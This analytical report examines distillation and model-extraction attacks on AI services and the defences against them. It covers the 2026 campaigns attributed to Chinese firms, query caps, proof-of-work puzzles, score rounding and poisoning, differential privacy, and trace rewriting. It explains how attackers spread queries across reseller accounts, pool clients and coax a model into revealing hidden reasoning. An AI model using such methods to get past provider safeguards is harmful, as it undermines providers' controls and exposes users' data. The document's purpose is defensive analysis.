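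Even so, Lambert did not think distillation was crucial to what the Chinese companies had achieved. One of his reasons is that answers from a stronger model don't automatically help. Researchers have seen many cases where training on a particular model's answers unexpectedly made the student model worse, and finding out which data to use and how takes research. His other main reason is that the best models now depend on large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. The model has to generate those attempts itself, which takes most of the computing power, and another company's answers can't replace them.

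Lambert also described distillation as a way to get more computing power. A company that can't buy enough chips can pay an American provider to run a model, then keep the output. On this view, distillation does benefit the company, but more by saving it money and time than by giving it secrets. Lambert isn't neutral either, since Olmo 3's developers used a lot of model-generated data and he considers most such use benign.

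His token estimate depends heavily on the assumed length of an exchange. At 1,000 tokens each, the February total for Moonshot and MiniMax would be about 16 billion tokens, slightly less than Olmo 3's dataset. The exchange counts reported later are also much larger than those he had. DeepSeek's count rose from 150,000 in Anthropic's February post to 12.1 million in two weeks of July, so his reason for dismissing the earlier campaign no longer applies to the company. At his range of lengths, Alibaba's exchanges would total 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens. His point about reinforcement learning doesn't depend on these numbers, although a company can also use another model to write practice tasks or grade the attempts, and Anthropic reported both uses.

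Release dates provide a partial check. The US agencies state that Moonshot extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most capable generally available model, to train Kimi K3. Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July. A Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, had already mocked a similar accusation that month by writing, "We trained a brand new frontier model in JUST 15 DAYS." Shen quotes the post, which was not a company statement.

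Xian's argument is a strong one against the idea that K3 was based on Fable, because nobody trains a model of that size from scratch in two weeks. But K3 could still have been fine-tuned on Fable's answers late in its training. The argument also doesn't address Moonshot's alleged use of earlier Claude models, which is most of what Anthropic alleges. Anthropic reports that the requests Moonshot relayed went overwhelmingly to Opus, a different line of Claude models. The only attempt to copy Fable that it describes was by Zhipu, which gave up. Anthropic, which owns Fable, has not repeated the agencies' claim about K3, though it would have had strong reason to if its logs supported the claim.

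The OpenAI campaign can't have contributed much to K3 either. Its activity was low at first and reached thousands of users only on 24 and 25 July, more than a week after K3's launch. If Moonshot was behind the campaign and used the answers, most of them went into a later model.

In their advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, while R1 had come out at the start of the year. DeepSeek continued to update V3, so later versions could have used answers from both models, but in that case the agencies' dates are wrong. The error doesn't make the whole account false, but it suggests that the agencies were less careful about which data went into which model than readers might expect.

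Everyone involved has an interest in how much the copying is thought to have helped. In its February post, Anthropic said that it has consistently supported US export controls on advanced chips. It argued that people wrongly take the rapid progress of Chinese companies as a sign that the controls don't work, when the progress depends "in significant part" on abilities extracted from American models. This argument holds only if the answers collected from those models made a real difference, which is what Anthropic is least able to observe. The Chinese government, by contrast, has an interest in presenting the progress as home-grown.

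A proper test would be to train the same model twice, with and without the disputed answers, and compare the results. Only the accused companies could run it. DeepSeek made a similar comparison of smaller models trained with and without R1's traces, but R1 was its own model. No company has published such a comparison for answers taken from a competitor.

### Model inversion outside research

The campaigns that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI describe were all attempts to copy a model's abilities, and none of the three companies reports that anyone reconstructed training data in them. This fits MITRE's lower rating for inversion than for extraction. Nasr and colleagues and Ahmed and colleagues did recover training text from commercial models, but they were researchers testing for a weakness. This evidence therefore includes no documented case of an attacker inverting a deployed service.

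The copying campaigns caused a serious leak of private information, but the information was in the queries themselves and was not recovered from a model's training data. When Moonshot, DeepSeek and Xiaomi passed their users' conversations to Claude, they included whatever the users had typed. Anthropic found names, email addresses and company data from hundreds of people, and working passwords for a Russian government database. The users thought they were talking to one company's model while another company received their data.

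Google Threat Intelligence Group says that copying attacks don't typically put average users at risk, because they don't threaten the confidentiality, availability or integrity of AI services. The relayed conversations are a partial exception, since the harm came from how companies obtained the queries. Google's reassurance wouldn't apply to inversion, which puts at risk the people whose records the model was trained on.

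The lack of reported cases is only modest evidence that inversion is rare. A provider that reported inversion would be admitting that its model had leaked training data, whereas reporting copying presents the provider as the victim. The providers have also built their detection systems to find large, coordinated campaigns, and an attack as small as Nasr and colleagues' $200 of queries to ChatGPT would hardly stand out among millions of exchanges a day.

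## What a limit on queries per client can and cannot prevent

A provider can limit how fast a client sends queries, limit how many it sends in total, or charge for each one. A rate limit restricts only speed, so a client allowed 1,000 queries a day can still send 365,000 in a year. A client that has used up a lifetime quota must stop or ask for more. A price per query sets no maximum but makes a large attack expensive. Subscriptions combine a fixed fee with a rate limit, so queries below the limit cost the subscriber nothing extra.

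The differences matter most when an attacker opens more accounts. Ten accounts have ten times the rate limit and ten times the quota of one, but if they pay by the query, their total bill is the same. Suppose an attack needs $N$ queries, and the attacker has $k$ accounts that each cost $c$ to set up and can send $r$ queries a day at a price of $p$ each. Then

$$\text{time} = \frac{N}{kr}, \qquad \text{cost} = pN + ck.$$

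Truong and colleagues used 20 million queries to copy a CIFAR-10 classifier. At 1,000 queries per account per day, this would take 55 years with one account or 20 days with a thousand, for the same query fees. In general, if each account can make at most $q$ queries during an attack, an attacker who needs $N$ queries must have at least $N/q$ accounts. Price is the only restraint that isn't weakened by splitting the work among accounts, but it restrains only attackers who pay it. Resellers who use stolen cards and keys don't pay, and a shared subscription spreads one fee over many queries.

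### Where a cap fits between customers and attackers

A cap can stop an attack without hurting customers only if the busiest honest client needs fewer queries than the attack does. For some models the gap between the two is wide, but its size depends on what the attacker already has. In *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022) used several attacks to copy a CIFAR-10 classifier that was 95.6% accurate. An attacker with suitable unlabelled photographs needed 8,000 queries for a copy with 91.7% accuracy. One who had to generate images needed 20 million queries, 2,500 times as many, for a copy with 87.2% accuracy.

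The table shows how long one account would take to send the queries used in several experiments.

| Target and attacker's inputs | Queries | At 100 a day | At 1,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-class logistic regression, average | 41 | Under a day | Under a day |
| Logistic regression for digits, on Amazon | 650 | 7 days | Under a day |
| Credit-rating tree, on BigML | 1,150 | 12 days | 2 days |
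| CIFAR-10, suitable photographs (Dziedzic and colleagues) | 8,000 | 80 days | 8 days |
| Eye disease, public photographs | 60,000 | 600 days | 60 days |
| House numbers, generated images | 2 million | 55 years | 5.5 years |
| CIFAR-10, generated images | 20 million | 548 years | 55 years |

If the heart-risk model is a two-class logistic regression, a clinic that sees 40 patients a day sends enough queries in just over a day to copy it, so no cap could protect the model and leave it usable. A cap suits the eye disease classifier better. A clinic that photographs 50 patients each working day would take nearly five years to send 60,000 images. A limit of 100 a day wouldn't affect that clinic, but a thief with one account would need 600 days to send the 60,000 images. A national screening programme would need an exception, which the provider could write into a contract.

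A limit on queries per client suits a complicated, specialised model whose customers submit one case at a time and whose likely attackers lack good images of their own.

A limit on queries per client works much less well for language models sold to developers, because one honest customer may be an app with thousands of users. Anthropic found a studio whose dating apps passed off Claude's messages as human, sending about 2.36 million in two weeks. Those apps were fraudulent, but an honest companion app with the same 25,000 or so users might need just as many messages, or roughly 170,000 a day. A cap high enough for that app would also allow the whole DeepSeek campaign that Anthropic reported in February, which came to just over 150,000 exchanges.

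Providers also set limits for reasons unrelated to theft. Anthropic announced higher usage limits for Claude together with a deal for more computing capacity, which suggests that it uses limits largely to ration capacity.

### How little each account needs to send

Dividing the exchanges in the 2026 disclosures by the number of accounts gives these averages:

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account | Average per account per day |
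|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, reported in February | Over 16 million | About 24,000 | 670 | Period not stated |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 | 1,150 | 26 |
| Alibaba, at its peak | Nearly 3 million in a day | Over 3,500 | – | 860 |
| Moonshot's relayed requests, ten days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 56 | 6 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 270 | 13 |

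The Moonshot accounts averaged about as many requests a day as a person who occasionally asks a chatbot for help. A limit of 100 requests a day per account would have been far above the average in three of the four cases with a daily figure. With that limit, Alibaba would have needed 30,000 accounts at its peak instead of 3,500. That is a real obstacle, but one reseller was already running more than 20,000 accounts.

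These averages hide a lot of variation. The two Alibaba rows differ by a factor of 33, partly because one covers six weeks and the other a single day. Some accounts may have lasted only hours before a ban, which would lower the average. Others also carried unrelated traffic, so their total queries were higher than the counts of distillation exchanges.

Suppose 2,400 of the 24,000 accounts in the first row sent nine tenths of the traffic, or 6,000 exchanges each, and the rest sent about 74 each. A quota of 1,000 per account would then have cut the total from 16 million to about 4 million. But if the resellers had responded by spreading the traffic evenly, the same 24,000 accounts could have sent all 16 million without reaching the quota. Nobody outside Anthropic knows which distribution is closer to what happened.

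### Clients who pool what they learn

The decision-tree monitor in *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm* sets its limit on how much clients have learned instead of how many queries they have sent. In one version, the monitor trains its own decision tree on a client's queries and the answers, then compares this tree with the owner's on a set of test records.

The comparison uses entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, where $p_i$ is the share of a group's records with label $i$. With two labels, entropy is 1 bit for an even mixture and zero if all the labels are the same. A tree's information gain is how much sorting the records into its leaves lowers their average entropy. The client's extraction status is the gain from the monitor's tree as a percentage of the gain from the owner's tree.

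Suppose that 50 of 100 test patients are at risk and the owner's tree separates them perfectly, for a gain of 1 bit. The monitor's tree sorts them into two groups of 50, each with five misclassified patients. Each group has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the gain is 0.53 bits and the status is only 53%, even though the tree already classifies 90% of the patients correctly. An owner would have to account for this difference when setting the alarm.

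The other version uses less memory. For each leaf of the owner's tree, it keeps only the range of values the client has submitted, and estimates how much of the leaf's region those ranges cover. This version produced the estimates that rose from 28% for one attacker to 69% for five. A quota of 1,000 queries per client would not have stopped any of these attackers. Together, the five learned only about two and a half times as much as one, presumably because they ran the same attack separately and often repeated each other's queries.

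Finding the colluders is harder than measuring what they know, because a thousand clients can form about 8 trillion groups of five. The monitor therefore starts with the client whose queries reveal the most, then repeatedly adds the client whose queries add the most new information until the group has five members. This takes about 5,000 comparisons but can miss the most dangerous group.

It also identifies clients who could rebuild the model together, but it doesn't show that they are trying to. Five busy clinics unaware of each other may cover the tree as thoroughly as five colluding clients. An owner who capped clients' joint knowledge would cut these clinics off because they had asked different questions.

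Purchased transcripts, such as those Anthropic says SenseTime bought, are an extreme case of the same problem. If 100,000 people each have 50 exchanges with a model through a service that keeps logs, the service has transcripts of 5 million exchanges to sell. The model's provider could reduce that number only by serving fewer people or allowing each person fewer queries.

### Reconstructing data within a cap

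Model inversion can need very few queries. Fredrikson and colleagues' attacks on survey respondents took two or four per person, so no usable cap would prevent an attack on one known person. A cap could slow an attack on many people. With a limit of 100 queries a day and four queries per person, an attacker could test 25 people a day and would need 400 days for a list of 10,000.

Caps look much more effective against the reconstruction of faces. In the 2015 experiments, reconstructing a face from the simplest model took about 115,000 queries, or 115 days at 1,000 a day. The more complex models took at least 64 million queries per face, or 175 years. But an attacker who first copies the simplest model needs only about 10,300 queries in principle, which would take 11 days at the same rate, and the provider can't limit searches on the copy.

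A cap on queries therefore protects against this kind of inversion only if it keeps the attacker from making a good enough copy of the model. It may do so when the model is a large network, since inverting a rough copy can produce the wrong face.

When a language model reproduces its training text, a cap on queries limits how many passages an attacker can collect. This helps a publisher worried about a whole book, but it helps less if a single passage contains somebody's phone number, because one successful query is enough to reveal it.

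### What attackers have to spend

A limit on queries per client makes copying a model slower and more expensive. If each account can send $q$ queries before it reaches its quota or the provider bans it, each answer costs the attacker $p + c/q$, where $p$ is the fee per query and $c$ is the cost of an account.

Suppose an account costs $5 to set up and a long answer costs 10 cents. Collecting 16 million answers at 670 per account would cost about $1.7 million. Cutting the quota to 100 would raise that by 40%, to $2.4 million, but an honest customer who needed 300 answers could no longer get them. A lower quota costs the attacker more, but it may well hurt honest customers first.

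Resellers seem to plan for the cost of banned accounts. According to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, the reseller CloseAI lists a "ban cost" among its operating expenses. CNAS also found that the leading seller of Claude access on Chinese shopping sites had completed over 50,000 transactions. Through a reseller, a company that copies models can thus share the expense of lost accounts with thousands of people who only want help with coding or translation.

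Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* argues that technical defences can't change attackers' incentives, because companies that get caught face almost no consequences, and calls for US government sanctions instead. The argument is convincing about deterrence, but a limit on queries can be useful without deterring anyone, because it can slow the copying. A copy of this year's best model is worth less next year, so an attacker who needs ten months instead of one ends up with a less valuable copy.

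Limits also make attackers easier to find. Each extra account needs an email address, a payment method and an internet connection. If attackers reuse any of these, as in the DeepSeek campaign, the provider can use them to link the accounts. An attacker who uses fewer accounts has to run each one close to its limit, which is also conspicuous. The NSA, CISA and the FBI advise providers to look for new accounts that immediately reach maximum usage and for subscriptions whose usage is out of proportion to the fee.

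A low limit for new accounts would be especially useful after a ban. If the provider allowed 50 queries a day until it had checked a customer's identity, 5,000 replacement accounts could collect 250,000 answers a day. At 600 queries each, they could collect 3 million, about as many as Alibaba collected per day at its peak. Many honest customers send few queries at first anyway, though a business that moves an existing product to a new provider needs many from the start.

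### Charging suspicious clients in computing time

Dziedzic and colleagues propose a limit that depends on what a client asks. The client's computer has to solve a puzzle, called a proof of work, before it can read an answer. The puzzle is similar to those used in bitcoin. The provider sends a string of characters, and the computer tries adding different endings until a scrambling function turns the whole string into a number that begins with $k$ zeros in binary. This takes $2^k$ attempts on average, so each extra zero doubles the work. The provider can check the solution in one step.

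The difficulty of the puzzles depends on how much the client's queries have revealed. To measure this, the provider trains a panel of models on its own data (50 of them for CIFAR-10) and has them vote on each query. If 49 agree, the answer reveals little about the training data, but if the vote splits 20 to 18 with the rest going to other classes, it reveals more. The provider keeps a running total for each client and compares it with the total expected from an ordinary client after the same number of queries. As the gap widens, the time needed to solve the puzzles grows exponentially.

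The table shows the results for CIFAR-10. The last column is the accuracy of a copy trained on the answers.

| Client | Queries | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Increase | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary client | 9,000 | 148 seconds | 182 seconds | 1.2 times | 65.7% |
| Attacker with suitable photographs | 8,000 | 132 seconds | 163 seconds | 1.2 times | 91.7% |
| Attacker with CIFAR-100 photographs (Knockoff Nets) | 30,000 | 8 minutes | 24 hours | 174 times | 87.8% |
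| Attacker with generated images | 20 million | 3.7 days | 34 days | 9 times | 87.2% |

The defence adds about half a minute to an ordinary client's 9,000 queries and leaves the answers as accurate as before. The same is true for the attacker who makes the best copy. That attacker sends the same sort of photographs as an ordinary client, so the defence has no basis for imposing a longer delay.

Also, the 174-fold increase lengthens the attack from eight minutes to only about a day. A processor core rents for a few cents an hour, so a day of puzzles costs a dollar or two, while the query fees would be $30 to $60 at the usual $1 to $2 per thousand images. An attacker in a hurry can also solve many puzzles at once on different machines, as Dziedzic and colleagues acknowledge. The provider could make the puzzles harder, but would then have to be more certain that it was giving them to the right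 clients.

An honest customer with slightly unusual photographs might face a delay similar to an attacker's. After 9,000 queries, the attacker with CIFAR-100 photographs had a running total only 18% above the ordinary client's, yet the time its queries took rose from 148 seconds to more than six and a half hours. The experiment can't show how often honest customers would face such delays, because its ordinary clients drew their images at random from the same kind of data the model had learned from. Dziedzic and colleagues suggest allowing a range of normal totals if real customers vary a lot.

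An attacker can reset the running total by opening a new account. One proposal is to price each query separately, so that an attacker would pay the same through one account or a thousand. Its proposers did not test this version. It would behave like a price that rises with the information in an answer, but unlike an ordinary query fee, an attacker couldn't pay it with a stolen credit card.

Puzzles waste electricity and take longer on slow computers. Dziedzic and colleagues mention an alternative in which special hardware proves that the client's processor has been idle for a set time. This amounts to a rate limit that gets stricter as a client's queries reveal more.

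### Identity checks and shared limits

A provider can also try to apply the limit to something harder to get many of than an account. According to 机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, OpenAI began restricting how many paid accounts could use the same device or payment card in early November. Anthropic may require clients to verify their identity when it sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and bans those who fail. Neither approach ties a limit firmly to one organisation. For example, one of Alibaba's account pools used virtual payment cards and disposable email addresses, and routed its traffic through home internet connections.

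A provider can give linked accounts one shared limit. Moonshot's 5,380 accounts relayed about 30,000 requests a day, and a shared limit of 1,000 a day would have stopped 97% of those requests. But this works only if the provider links nearly all the accounts. If it had missed a tenth of them, those 538 accounts could have relayed all 30,000 requests at about 56 a day each, which would still be unremarkable.

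Many providers would rather ban a group of linked accounts than slow it down. 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese news report on OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, reports that OpenAI bans thousands to tens of thousands of coordinated accounts a week. It describes the aim as making copying slower and more expensive and leaving copiers with less material, which is more modest than stopping them.

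Sharing a limit between companies is harder still. A customer can reach the same OpenAI model through OpenAI, Microsoft or Amazon, so three separate limits triple the allowance. CNAS reports that Amazon promises its cloud customers not to pass their queries and answers to the models' developers. American firms are also unsure whether competition law and the Stored Communications Act, a privacy statute, allow them to exchange warning signs. CNAS recommends official guidance to settle this, and a shared database of coded fingerprints that would let companies recognise matching queries without revealing the text.

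Limits per client are also hard to apply to aggregators such as OpenRouter, because the model's provider may not see the aggregator's individual customers. A strict limit on the aggregator would restrict all its customers in order to stop one attacker, while a generous limit would let the attacker continue.

### The cost to honest clients

Stricter enforcement can lock out people who have copied nothing. When many ChatGPT users reported losing their accounts on 8 November, 机器之心 found that most complaints came from people who had resold or shared access, but some came from verified students and from users who said they had only ever used their accounts themselves. OpenAI had not yet explained the bans. The complaints are poor evidence of how often bans are mistaken, since banned resellers have good reason to claim innocence. But the losses can be serious, with users describing lost prompts,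 half-finished projects and client work. In an earlier case, OpenAI restored a security researcher's account after 11 days and apologised.

Maldonado warns in *The United States Needs a Strategic Response to Adversarial AI Distillation* that poorly calibrated responses to distillation could damage the wider AI ecosystem. Small companies are particularly exposed, because a firm with one product and one account can't move its traffic to another account, as a reseller can.

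Independent researchers have a similar problem. Testing whether a model leaks its training data or gives unfair answers can take many queries, often repetitive ones. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used up to 40 million queries to measure the width of a single OpenAI model, with the company's permission. Without permission, a researcher's queries would look much like a thief's, and a provider could prevent an unwelcome finding by refusing permission.

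Providers can offer verified researchers higher limits, but attackers apply for them too. Anthropic says that fraudulent accounts most often exploit the routes for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, and it has tightened its checks on all three.

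## Defences that change the answers

A query limit restricts how many answers a client can collect but leaves each answer as informative as before. A provider can also answer every query but reveal less in each answer. An attacker can't get around this by opening more accounts, because every account gets the same weakened answers. Honest clients get them too, so the defence is worthwhile only if it removes information that an attacker needs and honest clients can do without.

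### Rounded and hidden scores

The simplest way to make an answer less informative is to round its confidence scores. An attacker can recover the toy heart-risk model, $2x_1 - x_2 + 0.5$, almost exactly from three scores given to three decimals. The table shows the results of the same calculation with coarser scores. The last column gives the attacker's copy's score for a patient at (1, 1), where the original model gives 0.818.

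| Rounding | Scores returned | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | $b$ | Copy's score at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two decimals | 0.62, 0.92, 0.38 | 1.95 | −0.98 | 0.49 | 0.812 |
| One decimal | 0.6, 0.9, 0.4 | 1.79 | −0.81 | 0.41 | 0.800 |

If the interface gives answers to two decimals, the copy's label for a patient with average exercise changes at $x_1 = -0.251$ instead of $-0.25$, so the two models give nearly every patient the same label. Even with one decimal, the threshold moves only to $-0.226$.

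Tramèr and colleagues found much the same with real models. For logistic regressions, rounding to four or five decimals made no difference. Rounding to two or three weakened the attack, but it still did far better than an attack using labels alone. Rounding protected decision trees more, because the attack on them uses the scores to tell leaves apart. Scores of 0.871 and 0.902, for example, both become 0.9 when rounded to one decimal.

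Rounding also worked against the 2015 face reconstruction attack, which measures how the score responds to tiny changes in each pixel. When Fredrikson and colleagues rounded scores to the nearest 0.1, the attack produced no image, because the pixel changes were too small to affect the rounded score. That result is less reassuring now that other attacks can reconstruct faces from labels alone.

How much rounding harms honest clients depends on how they use the scores. A clinic that sorts patients into three groups may not need the third decimal. But if the model predicts a rare disease, risks of 0.4% and 0.04% both round to 0.00, and a doctor may well want to know which patient is ten times as likely to have it.

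Hiding the scores altogether is the most extreme of these defences. Tests by Atli's team suggest that it helps most when a model has many labels. An attacker can still copy a two-class logistic regression with about 2,050 queries, which would take one account about three weeks at 100 queries a day. Hiding the scores also means the clinic can no longer tell a patient who is barely "medium risk" from one who is clearly so.

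### Deliberately misleading scores

A provider can falsify the scores instead of hiding them. Suppose the heart-risk model computes 0.07 for low, 0.62 for medium and 0.31 for high, and the interface swaps the low and high scores. The label is still "medium", but a copy trained on this answer learns to score low risk above high risk for this patient.

Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, who also developed Knockoff Nets, presented a more systematic version in *Prediction Poisoning* (2019). Their defence estimates how an attacker's copy would adjust its weights after seeing the true scores. It then looks for false scores, within a set distance of the true ones, that would push the weights in as different a direction as possible. They reported that this multiplied the copy's error rate by up to 85 with little effect on ordinary users.

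An error rate can't exceed 100%, so a factor of 85 is possible only if the undefended copy was wrong less than 1.2% of the time. The figure therefore comes from a very easy task and doesn't indicate how much the defence would help on a hard one. The researchers also measured the effect on users by label accuracy and the size of the changes to the scores. Neither measure would detect a doctor sending home a patient whose second most likely category was "high".

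Falsifying scores without ever changing the top label can't protect a model better than returning only labels, because an attacker can ignore the scores. Stronger protection requires returning some wrong labels. Mei and colleagues return these only to accounts that their detector has flagged, so the only honest clients affected are those flagged by mistake.

### Differential privacy

Unlike rounding and falsifying, which change answers after the model has computed them, differential privacy changes the training so that no single record has much influence on the finished model. Training normally consists of many small updates to the weights. In the most common differentially private method, the developer limits how much each record can contribute to an update and then adds random noise to the update.

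Let $D$ and $D'$ be two sets of training data that differ in one record. A training procedure $M$ is differentially private if, for every set $S$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[M(D') \in S].$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy. However many queries an attacker sends, they can multiply their odds that a patient's record was in the training data by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. An attacker who starts at 50% can therefore become at most $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$ certain. Most practical versions also allow a tiny probability $\delta$ that the guarantee fails.

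Abadi, Chu and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, measured how much this reduces accuracy on handwritten digits. The table combines their results with the limit on the attacker's certainty, ignoring $\delta$.

| $\varepsilon$ | Attacker's certainty, at most | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 90% |
| 2 | 88% | 95% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 97% |
| No privacy | No limit | 98.3% |

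At $\varepsilon = 8$ the formal guarantee is nearly meaningless, though real attacks usually fall well short of the theoretical limit. Lowering $\varepsilon$ to 0.5 makes the guarantee meaningful, but the model then makes about six times as many mistakes as the ordinary one. Fredrikson and colleagues simulated the medical consequences for the warfarin model and found that enough noise to curb inversion would have increased patients' risk of stroke, bleeding and death.

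Language models can also be trained with differential privacy, but this makes them considerably less capable. In 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a model with a billion parameters, trained with $\varepsilon$ of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. When given the first 50 tokens of training passages, it showed no detectable memorisation of the next 50. Google judged it about as useful as non-private models from five years earlier.

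A warfarin model trained with differential privacy can still reveal the general link between genes and dose, because differential privacy limits only the extra risk a person takes by contributing a record. Yeom and colleagues measure this extra risk.

Training a model with a privacy guarantee does not stop model stealing. An attacker can still query the model and train a substitute on its answers. The substitute has the same privacy guarantee, because building it doesn't use the original records again. If a rival copied a hospital group's private heart-risk model, the patients would be no more exposed than before, but the group would lose its exclusive product.

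### Answers that make bad teaching material

A language model provider can try to make answers useful to readers but bad for training other models, usually by altering the reasoning trace.

Savani and colleagues proposed one method in *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025). Each time the model picks a token, the method shifts the probabilities towards tokens that would do the most harm to a student. The provider can't see the attacker's student, so it uses a small model of its own as a stand-in, or proxy. If $p(v)$ is the normal probability of token $v$, the adjusted probability is proportional to

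$$p(v)\, e^{\lambda \Delta(v)},$$

where $\Delta(v)$ estimates how much a small training step on $v$ would increase the proxy's errors, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the defence. Suppose a step in a solution could continue with either of two words, with probabilities of 60% and 40%. If $\Delta$ is −0.5 for the first word and 1 for the second, then with $\lambda = 1$ their probabilities become 25% and 75%.

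To estimate $\Delta$, the method makes a slightly worse version of the proxy and checks which tokens the worse version assigns a higher probability than the original does. The provider has to run both versions for every token, although both can be much smaller than the protected model.

On mathematics problems, Savani and colleagues found that this defence harmed student models more than making the teacher's word choice more random, for the same loss in the teacher's accuracy. But Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, object that when the defence is strong enough to work, it often produces unnatural or incoherent text. They make a similar criticism of a method that retrains the teacher's last layer. The strength of that method can't be changed without further training.

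In their own method, the teacher model writes its reasoning trace as usual, and a second language model rewrites the trace so that the answer stays correct and the text still makes sense but student models learn less from it. Another model proposes many candidate instructions for the rewriter, and the researchers score each one by how much accuracy proxy students lose after training on the rewritten traces. The best version reduced students' accuracy by up to 61.3%, while the teacher's accuracy stayed the same or improved. Stronger students lost more accuracy than weaker ones, possibly because they learned the corrupted reasoning more thoroughly.

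If these results hold up against real attackers, rewriting would be a much better trade-off than falsified scores. But the "up to" figure is the best case, and Ma and colleagues study an attacker who trains on one teacher's traces. The companies accused in 2026 allegedly took answers from several American models, and rewritten traces might hinder training less when they are only part of the data. It is also unclear what a customer gains from reading a rewritten trace, since it leads to the right answer but no longer records how the model got there.

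Some customers have permission to train on the answers. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, gives the example of adapting a model for the life sciences in its *Issue Brief* (2026). A provider would have to switch the rewriting off for these customers, which gives attackers a reason to pose as one of them.

### Nine defences under the same conditions

*DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) compared nine versions of simpler defences under identical conditions, whereas researchers usually test a new defence on models and tasks of their own choosing. The teacher, Qwen3-14B, answered 10,000 questions on mathematics, programming and general topics. Jiang altered the answers with each defence, trained a copy of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on each altered set, and tested the copies. The table shows the most revealing cases. Another language model assigned the conversation scores,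 which are out of 10.

| Defence | Mathematics | Programming | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 |
| Paraphrasing, at full strength | 69.4% | Little change | Little change |
| Wrong answers to 30% of questions | Little change | 93.9% | 7.63 |
| Removing the reasoning | 31.4% | Slightly better than no defence | Little change |

Jiang also tried milder paraphrasing, smaller shares of wrong answers, and cutting answers off after 512 or 1,024 tokens. Across nine defences and three tests, the student kept at least 93% of its undefended score in 26 of 27 results. The small improvements are probably noise. On the programming test, the gain from 91.5% to 93.9% is four of 164 problems, whereas removing the reasoning led the student to solve 182 fewer of the 500 mathematics problems.

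Programming may have escaped because a function shows how to solve the problem even without comments, whereas a bare answer like "42" does not.

The failure of paraphrasing is consistent with the success of trace rewriting, because the two methods chose their changes differently. Jiang's paraphraser was instructed to keep the content correct and was free to change the wording, which matters little for training a student model. Ma and colleagues searched for the changes that most damaged the student.

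These results come from an attacker who sends each question once and trains on whatever comes back. Jiang argues that a defence that fails against this attacker will also fail against a more careful one. The reverse doesn't follow, so the one defence that succeeded might still fail against a more careful attacker. The two models also belong to the same family, and student models from other families might respond differently.

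Another reason for caution about the fall from 67.8% to 31.4% is that the student had already scored 75.5% on the full version of the mathematics test before any of this training, according to Alibaba, which makes both models. The test conditions differ, but the student seems to have learned little mathematics from the teacher even without a defence. Training on bare answers may have taught it to skip steps it could already do. If so, the experiment shows that such answers can make a capable student worse, but is weaker evidence on whether they stop a student from learning an ability it lacks.

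The experiment also tested a more drastic measure than most providers use. Jiang had switched off the teacher's separate thinking mode, so the reasoning removed was the explanation in the visible answer. Providers typically hide the thinking trace but still return an explained answer, which a rival can learn from.

### What providers measured in 2026

A reasoning trace that a provider hides from users still exists inside the system, because the model needs it to continue the task. In the July campaign that OpenAI disclosed, the operators manipulated the model into reproducing its reasoning, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into a database. Hiding the trace works only as long as the model and the software around it can resist such attempts.

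Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) cites "early evidence" that new methods had cut the data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes the company as saying the number of reasoning tokens distillers extracted was "10 to 100 times lower" than before. A tenfold fall is 90% and a hundredfold fall is 99%, so these are probably the same measurement. If so, "data" means reasoning tokens, and the figure doesn't cover ordinary answers.

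A 99% fall in the number of traces would slow an attacker far more than a 90% fall. DeepSeek used 800,000 examples to train its smaller models. At the peak of the Alibaba campaign, Anthropic counted nearly 3 million exchanges a day. If each exchange would otherwise have yielded a full trace, a campaign of that size would need less than three days to collect 800,000 traces after a 90% fall, and almost four weeks after a 99% fall.

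Anthropic can also count only the harvesting it detects. If some attackers switched to methods it doesn't detect, the measured amount would fall even though they were still collecting data. Anthropic has better evidence than anyone outside the company, but no outsider has tested the claim.

Anthropic's safeguards against distillation wrongly intervene less than 0.1% of the time, according to 杨 (2026), *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%*, a Chinese news report on their announcement. If that is a share of requests, a service with 100 million requests a day could wrongly interfere with up to 100,000 of them. That may be tolerable if clients only have to repeat a question, but much less so if they lose their accounts. 杨 also reports that Anthropic considers the system about as robust as the one that stops Claude from helping to make biological weapons.

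OpenAI published a different kind of measurement on 20 November. It attacked its own models and counted how often the attacks extracted protected reasoning.

| Reasoning under attack | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| From earlier requests in a conversation | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| From the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

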